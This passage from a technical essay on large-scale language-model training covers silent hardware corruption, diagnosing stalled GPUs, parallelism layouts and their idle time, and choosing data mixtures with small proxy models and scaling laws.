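Gradient exchange then passes the error to every machine. Suppose four groups of GPUs compute gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for the same weight, which average 0.15. If a fault changes the last gradient to 1,000, the average becomes 250.1, and all four groups apply it. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing them won't reveal the error. As Wan and colleagues point out, combining the gradients also hides which machine the bad one came from.

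Some faults produce NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad gradient can make the gradient norm NaN. A program that rescales all the gradients by that norm will then turn every weight in the model into NaN, which an engineer will at least notice.

### Rare on 100 chips, routine on 100,000

Suppose that one chip in 10,000 develops a defect of this kind during a three-month run. The rate is invented, but it shows how the problem grows. If chips fail independently, the chance that at least one of N chips is defective is

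1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

A run on 100 chips has about a 1 per cent chance of including a defective one, so a team that trained continuously would wait 25 years, on average, for its first case. A run on 100,000 chips has a 99.995 per cent chance of including at least one, and the expected number is about ten.

Meta's experience suggests a similar rate. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption in the 32,000-GPU job to seven servers. If each server had one faulty GPU, about one GPU in 4,600 was faulty. The servers caused more than five interruptions each on average, which suggests that some were put back into use before anyone had identified them as faulty.

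An engineer would seldom meet the problem in ordinary work. In ByteDance's records, Wan and colleagues counted 148 incidents with NaN values among 778,135 training jobs over three months, or about one in 5,000. Someone who started one such job every working day would see an incident about once in 20 years. Jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had four incidents in a single month. The infrastructure caused three of them and the engineers' own code caused one, but all four had the same symptom.

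### Tracing corruption to one server

Some of Meta's investigations lasted for days. In one, engineers found that 32 consecutive weights in a single expert had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The model had two trillion weights, so the visible damage affected about one in 60 billion. The engineers used the weights' position in the model to identify the server responsible for them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

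The size of the jump also helps locate the fault. Adam keeps each update close to the learning rate even when a gradient is enormous, so a corrupted gradient alone could hardly have moved a weight that far. If Meta was using a similar optimizer, the fault probably corrupted the stored weights or the calculation of the update. The damage then stayed in one place, where engineers could find it, whereas an error that entered earlier and spread through the gradients might have been harder to notice.

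Testing the suspect machines often misses the fault because it doesn't recur on demand. ByteDance had a GPU error that appeared only with certain number formats, and only intermittently. Its engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines.

### Replaying the same training steps

Meta also built a test that runs a short, deterministic training job on a single server, so every healthy server must produce exactly the same checkpoint. Engineers run it on many servers and look for a checkpoint that differs from the rest. They don't need to know what the correct checkpoint is.

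Ordinary training would fail this test even on perfect hardware, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order the parts become ready, so two runs can diverge even when neither has an error.

To prevent this, Salpekar and colleagues feed every run the same data at each step and make every operation return the same output for the same input. They turn off the optimizations in FlashAttention, restrict Nvidia's neural-network library cuDNN to deterministic algorithms, and disable the feature that lets cuDNN try several routines and pick the fastest. After that, any difference between checkpoints, even in the last bit, is evidence of a fault.

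The test can still miss a bad machine, because the defect has to appear while the test is running. A defect that only the faster attention code triggers might never appear. But the method needs so little equipment that an engineer could learn it on two servers.

ByteDance uses exact replay to check software. After changing the code of a running job, its engineers sometimes go back several training steps and confirm that the new version reproduces the old loss curve bit for bit. This works only for changes that should not affect the arithmetic, because a correct change that adds numbers in a different order would fail the check.

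### Finding the machine that everyone is waiting for

A stalled GPU can stop the whole cluster without an error message. GPUs exchange data through collective operations, such as all-reduce, which every member of a group must join. If one GPU freezes, the others in its group wait, and so do the other groups those GPUs belong to, until thousands of healthy GPUs look as stuck as the broken one. Wan and colleagues note that the logs may show nothing until a time limit expires after 30 or 60 minutes. On 100,000 GPUs, half an hour of waiting wastes 50,000 GPU-hours.

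Meta's diagnostic tool collects a record of these operations from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool draws wait-for graphs, which have an arrow from each waiting item to the item it is waiting for. The first graph covers the collective operations. Its arrows lead to an operation that is not waiting for any other, which is where the blockage began.

The tool then draws a second graph of the GPUs taking part in that operation. Suppose eight GPUs in a server should be exchanging data, but GPU 5 never joined. Dozens of other operations may be waiting for the other seven GPUs, but the first graph traces the delay to this exchange, and the second shows an arrow from each of the seven to GPU 5. The records also show whether a GPU failed to join or joined and then made no progress.

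Finding slow machines requires a different test. The tool adds up the time each GPU spends in shared operations, over many operations, and flags the GPUs with the lowest totals as possibly slow, because they spent the least time waiting for others. For example, if seven GPUs join an operation after one second, the eighth joins after three, and the operation ends at 3.5 seconds, the first seven record 2.5 seconds each and the slow one records only 0.5.

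To measure the tool's accuracy, Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. In the remaining 33 or so, it gave a short list that included the right server, usually because it was hard to tell whether the sender or the receiver of a message was at fault.

Each of those jobs used only hundreds of GPUs. The tool can analyse more than 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds, but its accuracy at that scale is not well established. A larger cluster has more overlapping groups and a higher chance of two faults at once. The engineers also chose which failures to inject, and a real cluster can fail in ways nobody thought of. Still, this kind of search follows clear rules and software already does it, so a future team would lose little by never having done it by hand.

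### The bug that got the fewest votes

OpenAI's engineers faced a much less orderly problem while training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025. They described it in a recorded discussion, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes the main passages. The team had several unsolved problems with apparently unrelated symptoms, including a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss.

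The possible explanations included faulty hardware, some form of corruption, a mistake in the machine-learning code, and a race condition (an error that depends on which of two operations happens first). The actual cause was a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, the open-source library that many AI teams use to build their models. That explanation had received the fewest votes when the engineers voted on the most likely cause.

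The function, torch.sum, adds up numbers. OpenAI mostly used specialized GPU programs of its own choosing and fell back on PyTorch's operations in corner cases. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was reaching a branch that most users probably never reach. According to Timewell, only certain distributions of data triggered the bug, which made the function access the wrong part of memory. Such an access can crash a program or return a wrong but plausible number. That would explain both the crashes and the silent errors that Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes.

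Correcting the faulty line fixed all the remaining problems. The team had been treating symptoms of one bug as separate bugs, and could have kept replacing healthy hardware for some time.

This bug was visible because the run used so many GPUs. Suppose it caused one crash every 1,000 steps on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs (an invented size) and occurred independently on each GPU. On a single eight-GPU server, it would cause one crash every 1.25 million steps, almost three times the length of the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training. But once an engineer knew which data triggered the bug, one GPU would probably be enough to reproduce it. The decisive step was reading code carefully, a skill that doesn't depend on a cluster.

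OpenAI later made the opposite mistake in a different system. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes strange crashes in a service that searches data for ChatGPT. The engineers assumed they had one bug and ruled out hardware, because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. Studying individual crashes in detail did not explain them. The engineers then had ChatGPT write a program to classify every crash from the previous year, and found two separate patterns.

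One group of crashes came from a single physical machine with a faulty processor. These crashes were all in one region and had a clear starting date. The rest came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used library. The bug caused a crash only if an interruption arrived within a window of about a ten-billionth of a second, so each use of the error-handling code had a one in 100 million chance of failing. An overloaded server could use that code 10,000 times a second, so it would crash about every three hours.

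Several weeks of stress testing did not reproduce the hardware fault. The engineers found the faulty machine only because they had records from the whole fleet, and crashes of that kind stopped when they removed it.

Bugs in standard software, like the one in the GPT-4.5 case, are not rare. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) identifies 116 confirmed bugs that made PyTorch's compiler produce incorrect results. Tests of the model itself would miss many problems of this kind. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model before training, examines 18 silent training errors that other researchers had published. No such tool could have caught 15 of them, because they were in places such as data transfers between GPUs, the compiler or the software that coordinates the machines. The sample is small, but it suggests that an engineer who has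 only debugged models has had little practice with the parts of the system where most silent errors occur.

### Practising on faults that someone has planted

Researchers can study silent corruption at low cost by deliberately introducing errors while training small models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports experiments on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused NaN values, others caused a brief jump in the loss, the gradient norm or the attention logits, and some permanently changed the weights. The team built a detector for suspicious updates and found that repeating the latest training step was an effective remedy. This should work for an intermittent fault, but a chip that makes the same error every time would make it again.

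Where an error occurs also matters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. In the forward pass, errors in calculating attention's queries and keys did lasting damage. In the backward pass, location mattered much less than the scale of the gradients. The team therefore repeated only the query and key calculations, and elsewhere used safeguards that need less computation. This kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time.

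The upper end is high, more than Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost to interruptions of every kind. But this comparison leaves out the harm from corruption that nobody notices, which could be considerable. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that models trained on faulty machines reached a similar loss to the correct model, while their weights drifted towards a different solution. An engineer watching the loss would have seen nothing wrong. A different solution isn't necessarily worse, so the drift alone doesn't show how much harm the faults did.

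Known software bugs are even easier to preserve for practice. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking distributed training, reproduced 11 silent bugs in old versions of two widely used training libraries. In some, the software left out an all-reduce, so each GPU continued with only its own part of a sum. The tool caught all 11 and found three new bugs, which Nvidia confirmed. A trainee could look for the same 11 bugs without being told the answers.

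Planted faults are poor practice for deciding whether there is a fault, because the trainee already knows that something is wrong. In contrast, OpenAI's engineers estimated that about half of the things that worried them during the GPT-4.5 run turned out to be harmless. It is also impossible to plant a kind of failure that nobody has seen, and Timewell quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that the company's clusters produced types of failure unknown even to the hardware vendors. Engineers need records from a large fleet to learn how often each cause occurs, and therefore which to suspect first.

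Bronson's case shows that engineers can learn to use crash records to find a bad machine while running a fleet that serves existing models, which Scher and colleagues' draft would allow. They would get less practice with corruption that spreads, because a server answering users' questions doesn't merge its results into a shared set of weights after every step.

Companies could also keep some of the faulty servers they now remove. A real defect that appears only when the chip is hot or heavily loaded is a better test than an error inserted by a program, although the defect might change as the hardware ages. A faulty eight-GPU server and a healthy one for comparison would contain 16 GPUs, the most H100s the draft would allow outside a monitored facility.

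## Dividing a model across a cluster

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one accelerator, so engineers have to choose a parallelism layout, which determines the part of the model, the data and the computation that each chip handles. A bad layout can waste a large part of the cluster even if the resulting model is good. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), a training step for a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs took 72 seconds with the best layout and 96 seconds with one of the worst, and several other layouts ran out of memory.

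### Memory comes first

With Adam and 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes up 16 bytes during training: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two running averages. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, uses the same count. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, this comes to

405 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 terabytes

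An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 81 H100s. K2-Horizon's flagship needs about 6.1 terabytes. The K2 Team trained it on H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, so 44 H200s would hold it.

Neither count includes activations, the intermediate results that a GPU keeps from the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. Activations grow with the amount of text being processed. If they don't fit, engineers can discard some and recompute them later, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. The K2 Team did this for part of each layer. Meta saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid recomputation for Llama 3's ordinary sequences of 8,192 tokens.

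### Six ways to divide the work

Data parallelism splits only the batch. Each GPU or group of GPUs has a full copy of the model, and the copies exchange gradients once per step. This is simple and fast, but it saves no memory. The batch size also limits the number of copies, because a batch of 4,096 sequences can be split among at most 4,096 of them. Engineers can enlarge the batch, but Foreman warns that beyond a critical size the speed-up levels off and training becomes unstable.

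Sharded data parallelism also divides the batch, but removes the duplicate storage. Each of N GPUs permanently stores only 1/N of the weights, gradients and Adam averages. The GPUs collect a layer's weights from one another just before it runs and discard the copies afterwards. On eight GPUs, a model with a billion parameters takes 2 gigabytes per GPU instead of 16, but the weights cross the network in both the forward and the backward pass. The method works well only if each GPU can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

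Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across GPUs. Suppose a layer has to compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4, and one GPU stores the weight 3 while another stores the weight 4. The first GPU gets 3, the second gets 8, and they must add these results to get 11. They have to do this in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and the next calculation usually can't start until they finish. Tensor parallelism therefore tends to be too slow when it extends beyond the fast links inside a server.

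Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its results only to the next one, so the GPUs exchange little data. But the later stages are idle until the first results reach them.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models and puts different experts on different GPUs. Each token travels to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. If the router spreads tokens evenly over eight GPUs, about seven-eighths of this traffic leaves the GPU where it started. With 64 GPUs the share rises only slightly, to 63/64, but much of the traffic now has to leave the server over slower links. Because only a few experts process each token, there is also little computation to overlap with the communication. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by Nvidia on its training software,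 says this communication can take up to 60 per cent of training time for DeepSeek-V3 without optimization. Uneven routing adds to the delay, because some GPUs get too many tokens while others wait.

Context parallelism divides a long sequence among several GPUs. Attention compares tokens across the whole sequence, so the GPUs have to share their keys and values. Context parallelism makes sense when long documents fill the memory with activations, but for short ones it adds traffic between GPUs for little benefit.

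Large runs combine these methods, which multiplies the number of GPUs they need. A run with eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model uses 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

### Idle time in a pipeline

To keep a pipeline busy, engineers cut each copy's share of the batch into micro-batches and send them through one after another. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage needs one unit of time per micro-batch. The first stage finishes its work after m units, but the last micro-batch still has to pass through the other p − 1 stages. The whole job takes m + p − 1 units, and each stage works for only m of them. The idle fraction is therefore

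(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 16 pipeline stages and 16 micro-batches, the GPUs are idle for 15/31 of the time, or about 48 per cent. With 128 micro-batches, this drops to 15/143, or about 10 per cent. But using 128 micro-batches would require either a bigger batch or fewer copies of the model.

Meta used interleaving to reduce this idle time when training Llama 3. Each GPU holds several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block, so a micro-batch goes through each GPU several times. At the start and end of each pass, a GPU then waits for short slices rather than whole stages. Using V slices per GPU reduces idle time as much as using V times as many micro-batches.

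*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes pipeline slices of one layer each, which works out at eight per GPU. On 16,384 GPUs, each copy of the model processed 16 sequences per step. If each micro-batch was one sequence, the idle fraction was again 15/143, or 10.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a simple pipeline. On 8,192 GPUs, each copy processed 32 sequences, which lowers the idle fraction to 5.5 per cent. Each GPU should therefore have been about 5 per cent slower on the larger cluster. The measured speed fell by 7 per cent, from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so pipeline idling probably explains most of the drop.

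The formula assumes that all stages take equally long. But the last stage also computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the first stage needs extra memory. Meta removed one layer from each to restore the balance.

### What distance does to the layout

Messages take longer to arrive as they cross more of the network. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's cluster of over 100,000 GPUs, latency between racks in the same zone is 7 times the latency within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings.

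Communication delays slow tensor parallelism the most. In the Llama 3 layout, each GPU handles about eight layers and 16 micro-batches per step. With at least one exchange per layer in both the forward and backward passes, computation is interrupted about 256 times per step. In data parallelism, copies of the model exchange gradients far less often and can do some of it while they compute. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside each server, ran context and pipeline parallelism over longer distances, and ran data parallelism over the longest. Its fault-tolerant HSDP likewise keeps each replica inside one zone or building.

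Network capacity can also shrink with distance. Llama 3's cluster had groups of 3,072 GPUs that could communicate at full speed within a group, but the links between groups could carry only about 14 per cent of what the GPUs could send. In the newer cluster, the links between zones and between buildings can carry about 36 per cent. An engineer who moved from the first cluster to the second could reasonably send more traffic over long distances.

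### Two layouts for models of similar size

Llama 3's largest model and K2-Horizon's flagship have similar numbers of parameters, but their engineers divided them quite differently.

| | Llama 3 405B | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | All | About 6% |
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | 8 GPUs, within a server | 8 GPUs, within a server |
| Expert parallelism | None | The same 8 GPUs |
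| Pipeline parallelism | 16 stages | None |
| Data parallelism | 64 or 128 groups, partly sharded | Fully sharded across servers |
| Context parallelism | 16 GPUs, for 131,072-token sequences only | 4 GPUs, for 524,288-token sequences only |

Engineers usually judge a layout by its model FLOPs utilization, the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation. Llama 3's training reached 43 per cent on 8,192 GPUs, 41 per cent on 16,384 GPUs, and 38 per cent in the long-sequence stage.

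The K2 Team had already dropped the pipeline for an earlier model. *K2-V2* explains that each group of GPUs received only three sequences per step. Even a simple four-stage pipeline with three micro-batches would have been idle half the time. The team had considered dropping tensor parallelism instead, since it needs more communication, but kept it because it saved more memory. The H200's extra memory allowed the team to do without the pipeline.

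For the flagship, the K2 Team put tensor and expert parallelism on the same eight GPUs, so tokens stay within a server to reach their experts, but weights have to move between servers. In each pass, a GPU needs one eighth of the 379 billion parameters, or about 95 gigabytes if they are sent at 16 bits each. At the cluster's 400 gigabits per second per GPU, that transfer takes about 1.9 seconds, which the team has to overlap with computation. *K2-Horizon* describes a network in which all servers can communicate at full speed at once. On Llama 3's cluster, transfers between groups of servers could have taken up to seven times as long. The simpler layout therefore depends on costly hardware, and another team might not be able to copy it.

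The flagship's layout is also limited to 32,768 GPUs, because its batch has 4,096 sequences and eight GPUs work on each. To use more, the team would have to enlarge the batch, split the sequences or bring back the pipeline. A move to 100,000 GPUs would therefore require a redesign, though an engineer could work that out on paper without having used a cluster that large.

Different layouts add numbers in different orders and so round them differently, and the effects are harder to calculate in advance. Meta compared the loss under several layouts and found numerical problems that affected stability. In response, it added up gradients in 32-bit numbers.

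### How far software can choose

The number of possible layouts is finite, so a program can measure or predict how fast each one runs. Meta already had tools for estimating Llama 3's memory use and speed. *COPUS* goes further by changing the layout during training. It reports that the fastest layout depends on the batch size. When the batch is small, each copy of the model has too little work, so it is faster to use fewer copies and split each one more finely. When the batch is large, using more copies is faster.

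COPUS first measures the speed T of every layout that fits in memory, at a range of batch sizes. During training it estimates φ, a measure of how noisy the gradients are, and picks the combination of layout and batch size B with the highest score:

T × (1 + φ)/(B + φ) × √B

T is measured in sequences per second. The fraction falls as B grows because each extra sequence adds less new information. The √B term reflects the higher learning rate that a bigger batch allows. If every option ran at the same speed, the best batch size would be φ. Since φ typically rises during training, the best batch size grows, and a different layout may become the fastest. To avoid switching because of noise, COPUS switches only if the score improves by at least 10 per cent. Each test run changed its layout once or twice.

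COPUS reached the same loss 3.9 to 8.0 per cent sooner, on average, than the fastest alternative when training models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on 8 to 32 GPUs. The comparison was demanding because the developers had tuned the alternatives by trying every layout and didn't count the time this took. But COPUS doesn't consider sharded optimizers or context parallelism, so it could not have chosen either of the layouts in the table. It also needs new measurements for every combination of model and hardware, and taking them on 16,384 GPUs would use a lot of GPU time.

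Other programs predict a layout's speed instead of measuring it. *RATrain* (2026) reports errors of 2.3 to 2.9 per cent for a planner on the MT-3000, a supercomputer processor. *LM-SimBench* (2026) tested two simulators on six layouts of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The average error was 1.9 per cent for vTrain and 8.9 per cent for Calculon, yet both identified the fastest layout. A planner with some error can still find the fastest layout if its errors are similar across all the layouts.

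Larger clusters are harder to predict. *MemX* (2026) reports that its planner's average error rose from 12.2 per cent for 20 GPUs to 14.9 per cent for 60, and even these tests simulated part of the cluster. The paper expects the error to level off but says its test can't replace one on a real large cluster. For the 30-billion-parameter model in the 2023 timings, the three best layouts were within 1 per cent of one another, and the slow one took a third longer. A planner with a 15 per cent error would probably avoid the slow layout but might not find the best.

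### Emulating thousands of GPUs with a few

The most accurate results come from PrismLLM, which runs the real training program. Xi, Lao and colleagues (2026) present the system, developed mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba, in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*. It works through the GPUs of an imaginary cluster a few at a time, running each one's part of the program on real hardware and recording how long each calculation takes and which messages it waits for. It then combines the recordings into a timeline for the whole cluster. An engineer can pick a few GPUs to study, and those run the original program while other real GPUs replay the messages that the thousands of missing GPUs would have sent.

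The team checked PrismLLM against real clusters of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, using mixture-of-experts models with up to a trillion parameters. Its predicted step times were off by 0.58 per cent on average and 1.98 per cent at worst. SimAI, an ordinary simulator, was off by 77 per cent on average in the comparison. It left out the idle time in the pipeline and some of the work of routing tokens to experts. Even a simulator built for this purpose can be badly out of date, because somebody has to add each new technique by hand.

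PrismLLM also emulated 8,192 GPUs in under 80 minutes, though without a real cluster of that size for comparison. It used 32 servers with eight GPUs each, which is about 3 per cent of the emulated cluster, not the "less than 1 per cent" that Xi and colleagues give. An engineer who can wait longer needs only two servers. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow that many GPUs, 16 in total, outside monitored facilities, so engineers could practise this part of the work almost anywhere, if the draft's restrictions on research allowed it.

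This is much better practice than shrinking the job to fit a small cluster. A smaller job needs a smaller batch and fewer stages, which can change what limits its speed. Xi and colleagues give the example of moving activations out of GPU memory to save space. Whether this helps depends on what else the GPU is doing at the time, which is different in the smaller job.

### Slow machines and busy networks

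Because training is synchronous, one slow worker can delay all the others, but the best evidence suggests that this problem does not get worse on bigger clusters. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They recorded how long each operation took and calculated how fast the job would have been if similar operations had all taken the same time. Slow workers had delayed 42.5 per cent of the jobs by at least 10 per cent, but larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones.

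Many of the delays came from uneven pipeline stages, pauses while the program cleared unused memory, and differences in document length. Few came from faulty machines. The computation that attention requires grows with the square of a document's length, so one document of 8,000 tokens needs eight times as much as eight documents of 1,000 tokens combined. A GPU that gets the long document therefore finishes later than one that gets the eight short ones, though both have the same number of tokens. An engineer could learn to find and fix all of these problems on 128 GPUs.

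The study provides less evidence about network congestion, because ByteDance had built its network with spare capacity and tuned it carefully, and none of the jobs used expert parallelism, which produces heavy traffic. Only 3.6 per cent of the jobs, about 110, ran on 5,000 GPUs or more.

Congestion varies widely between clusters. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a stress test in which three jobs, each with thousands of GPUs, exchanged data constantly, and none lost more than 5 per cent of its bandwidth. *TRANSIT* (2026) cites studies of production clusters in which congestion affected up to about 36 per cent of jobs. It also reports that a job on 16 servers ran at half speed when one server's link was cut to a quarter of its normal speed. A team could repeat that experiment cheaply, but it would know in advance which link was slow.

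On the largest networks, even brief congestion can matter. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) points out that at 800 gigabits per second, a message of several megabytes arrives in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, so a tiny delay is a large share of the transfer time. The arithmetic is sound, though Nvidia sells the network equipment the paper describes. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) argues that accurate predictions need a model of congestion and broken links. MemX's developers say their planner omits new traffic patterns between servers, among other effects.

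Meta's engineers had to adapt the cluster network for Llama 3 to the layout. Training sends a few very large streams of data, which ordinary switches tend to spread unevenly across the available paths. The engineers split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams and used switches with more memory to absorb bursts. They could then turn off the usual congestion control on a 24,000-GPU cluster. It is hard to see how anyone could have been confident this would work without trying it on the real network. At over 100,000 GPUs, Si and colleagues found that traditional communication methods ran into limits on speed and delay.

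A fault in the software that divides a model across GPUs can look like a problem with the model itself. Engineers training Apertus, a Swiss language model, needed two changes before they could scale reliably to 4,096 GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) traces one problem to Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, which computed some gradients late. The gradient norm rose towards the end of training and the run became unstable. An engineer who saw only those symptoms might well have lowered the learning rate.

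Small tests can also miss overheating. In one of Xi and colleagues' jobs, a single GPU overheated and slowed down, which raised the time per step for the whole job from 5.63 to 6.38 seconds. Ordinary small-scale health checks missed the fault because they did not work the GPU hard enough. PrismLLM reproduced it without thousands of GPUs by running the real workload on pairs of servers.

### Retuning for new chips

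Engineers usually change how they divide a model when they move to a new generation of chips. For DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s, Nvidia's engineers used two-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism, and reached 368 trillion operations per second per GPU. On 256 of the newer GB200s, they dropped tensor parallelism, used four pipeline stages, kept the 64-way expert split and reached 1,048 trillion. That split suits the newer machines partly because a GB200 rack connects up to 72 GPUs with fast links, compared with eight in a typical H100 server. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from the new layout and how much from the faster chip.

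The procedure for finding a layout changes less between chip generations than the layout itself. Nvidia's engineers first look for layouts that fit in memory, then choose the fastest type, then measure where it still loses time. Someone who learned this procedure on H100s could apply it to GB200s but would have to repeat the measurements. PrismLLM can help only once the new chips exist, because it has to run the program on them.

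Those measurements need very little computation. By the 6ND estimate, one step of K2-Horizon's flagship takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A team could run about 2,100 steps before reaching the draft agreement's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. Xi and colleagues ran 85 steps for each of their full-size timings, so 2,100 steps would be enough to time 24 layouts. The team would still need access to the whole cluster, and operators who use it to serve existing models would have to stop doing so during the test.

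## Choosing the data mixture for a scale not yet tried

A data mixture is the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other sources in the training data. Engineers have to choose one before a large run starts, usually with the help of small proxy models, whose results they use to predict how a mixture will work in a much larger model. But the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one, and a poor choice doesn't cause a crash or loss spike that would alert engineers.

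### How a losing mixture can win at scale

Some text teaches a model quickly. Questions with worked answers, for example, soon improve a small model's test scores, but the supply is limited and the benefit levels off. Web text teaches more slowly, but it covers so much that a larger model can keep learning from it. An invented example shows what follows. Let s be the computation in a run relative to a pilot run, and suppose the final losses are

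Mix A: 1.80 + 0.90 × s^(−0.2)

Mix B: 1.70 + 1.10 × s^(−0.2)

The first number in each formula is a lower limit that more computation cannot reduce. The second term shrinks as the run grows.

| s | Loss with mix A | Loss with mix B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.39 |
| 32 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.03 | 1.98 |

The losses are equal when 0.20 × s^(−0.2) = 0.10, which gives s = 2⁵ = 32. Mix A has the lower loss below that point, and mix B has the lower loss above it. A team with pilots at s = 1 and s = 10 would find A better both times, and the only sign of the coming reversal would be that A's lead had shrunk from 0.10 to less than 0.03. The crossing point is also hard to forecast. If A's floor were 1.78 instead of 1.80, the mixes would cross at about s = 98, and if it were 1.75, they would cross at s = 1,024. The forecast therefore depends on small differences between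 two floors that no pilot run comes near.

Real models show the uneven gains that make such a crossing possible. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. For mathematics, the loss fell 2.4 times as much from the smallest model to the largest as from the smallest to the middle one. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3, so a much larger share of the improvement came from the last increase in size. In their fitted formula, the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall.

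Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why the best mixture moves. They treat a model as having room for a limited number of skills. All sources teach the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each also teaches rare skills of its own, and these compete for the remaining room. If that were the whole story, the best training mixture would always match the mixture of text on which the team wanted the model to do well. In practice it often doesn't, so the theory adds a second effect: the model also needs enough examples of each skill, and harder subjects need more. The loss on source i is then roughly

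cᵢ × xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ × (D × hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

where xᵢ is the room the model gives to that source, D is the number of training tokens and hᵢ is the source's share of them. The first term depends on the size of the model and the second on the amount of data, so the best shares can change with either.

### Ranking mixtures with hundreds of tiny models

The simplest methods assume that the ranking of mixtures stays the same at every scale. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, every one on a different random mixture of 17 sources. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss y from the shares x₁ to x₁₇:

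y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ω₁₇x₁₇

Each ω shows how much the loss changes as that source's share rises. The team also fitted a more flexible model made of decision trees, which can capture how sources help or hurt each other. Either model can score a million hypothetical mixtures in seconds. RegMix averages the 100 best-scoring mixtures and uses the result for the large run.

To test the assumption about rankings, the team trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on new mixtures. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.97 for the decision trees and 0.88 for the simple formula. At 7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the mixture chosen by RegMix also beat one chosen by people. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) re-analyses the same data and finds that simple sums of the shares recover most of the order, though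 this is less certain at 1 billion parameters, where there are only 64 mixtures.

These correlations are less reassuring than they look because the random mixtures ranged from almost none of a source to almost nothing else. A method can easily rank good mixtures above terrible ones without being able to order three sensible candidates. The proxies may also need to be bigger than RegMix's "1M" label suggests. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, found a rank correlation of only 0.73 between models with 1 million parameters and models with 1 billion, compared with about 0.9 for proxies of 15 million or more. They inspected RegMix's public code and concluded that its "1M" models were closer to 15 million. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the two teams count parameters, since RegMix leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up much of a tiny model.

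*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxy models are inaccurate for mathematics and code because they get too little training to learn either. It notes that many teams use mid-sized proxies instead, which take more compute. *AutoScale* (2024) reports that mixtures that do well in small runs can lose their advantage in larger ones. More encouragingly, *MergeMix* (2026) describes a mixture tuned on an 8-billion-parameter model that also beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion, though that is only a doubling in size.

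### Formulas that let the best mixture move

A mixture scaling law predicts the loss from the mixture and the size of the run together. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two versions. The additive law is

L = E + 1/(ΣCᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

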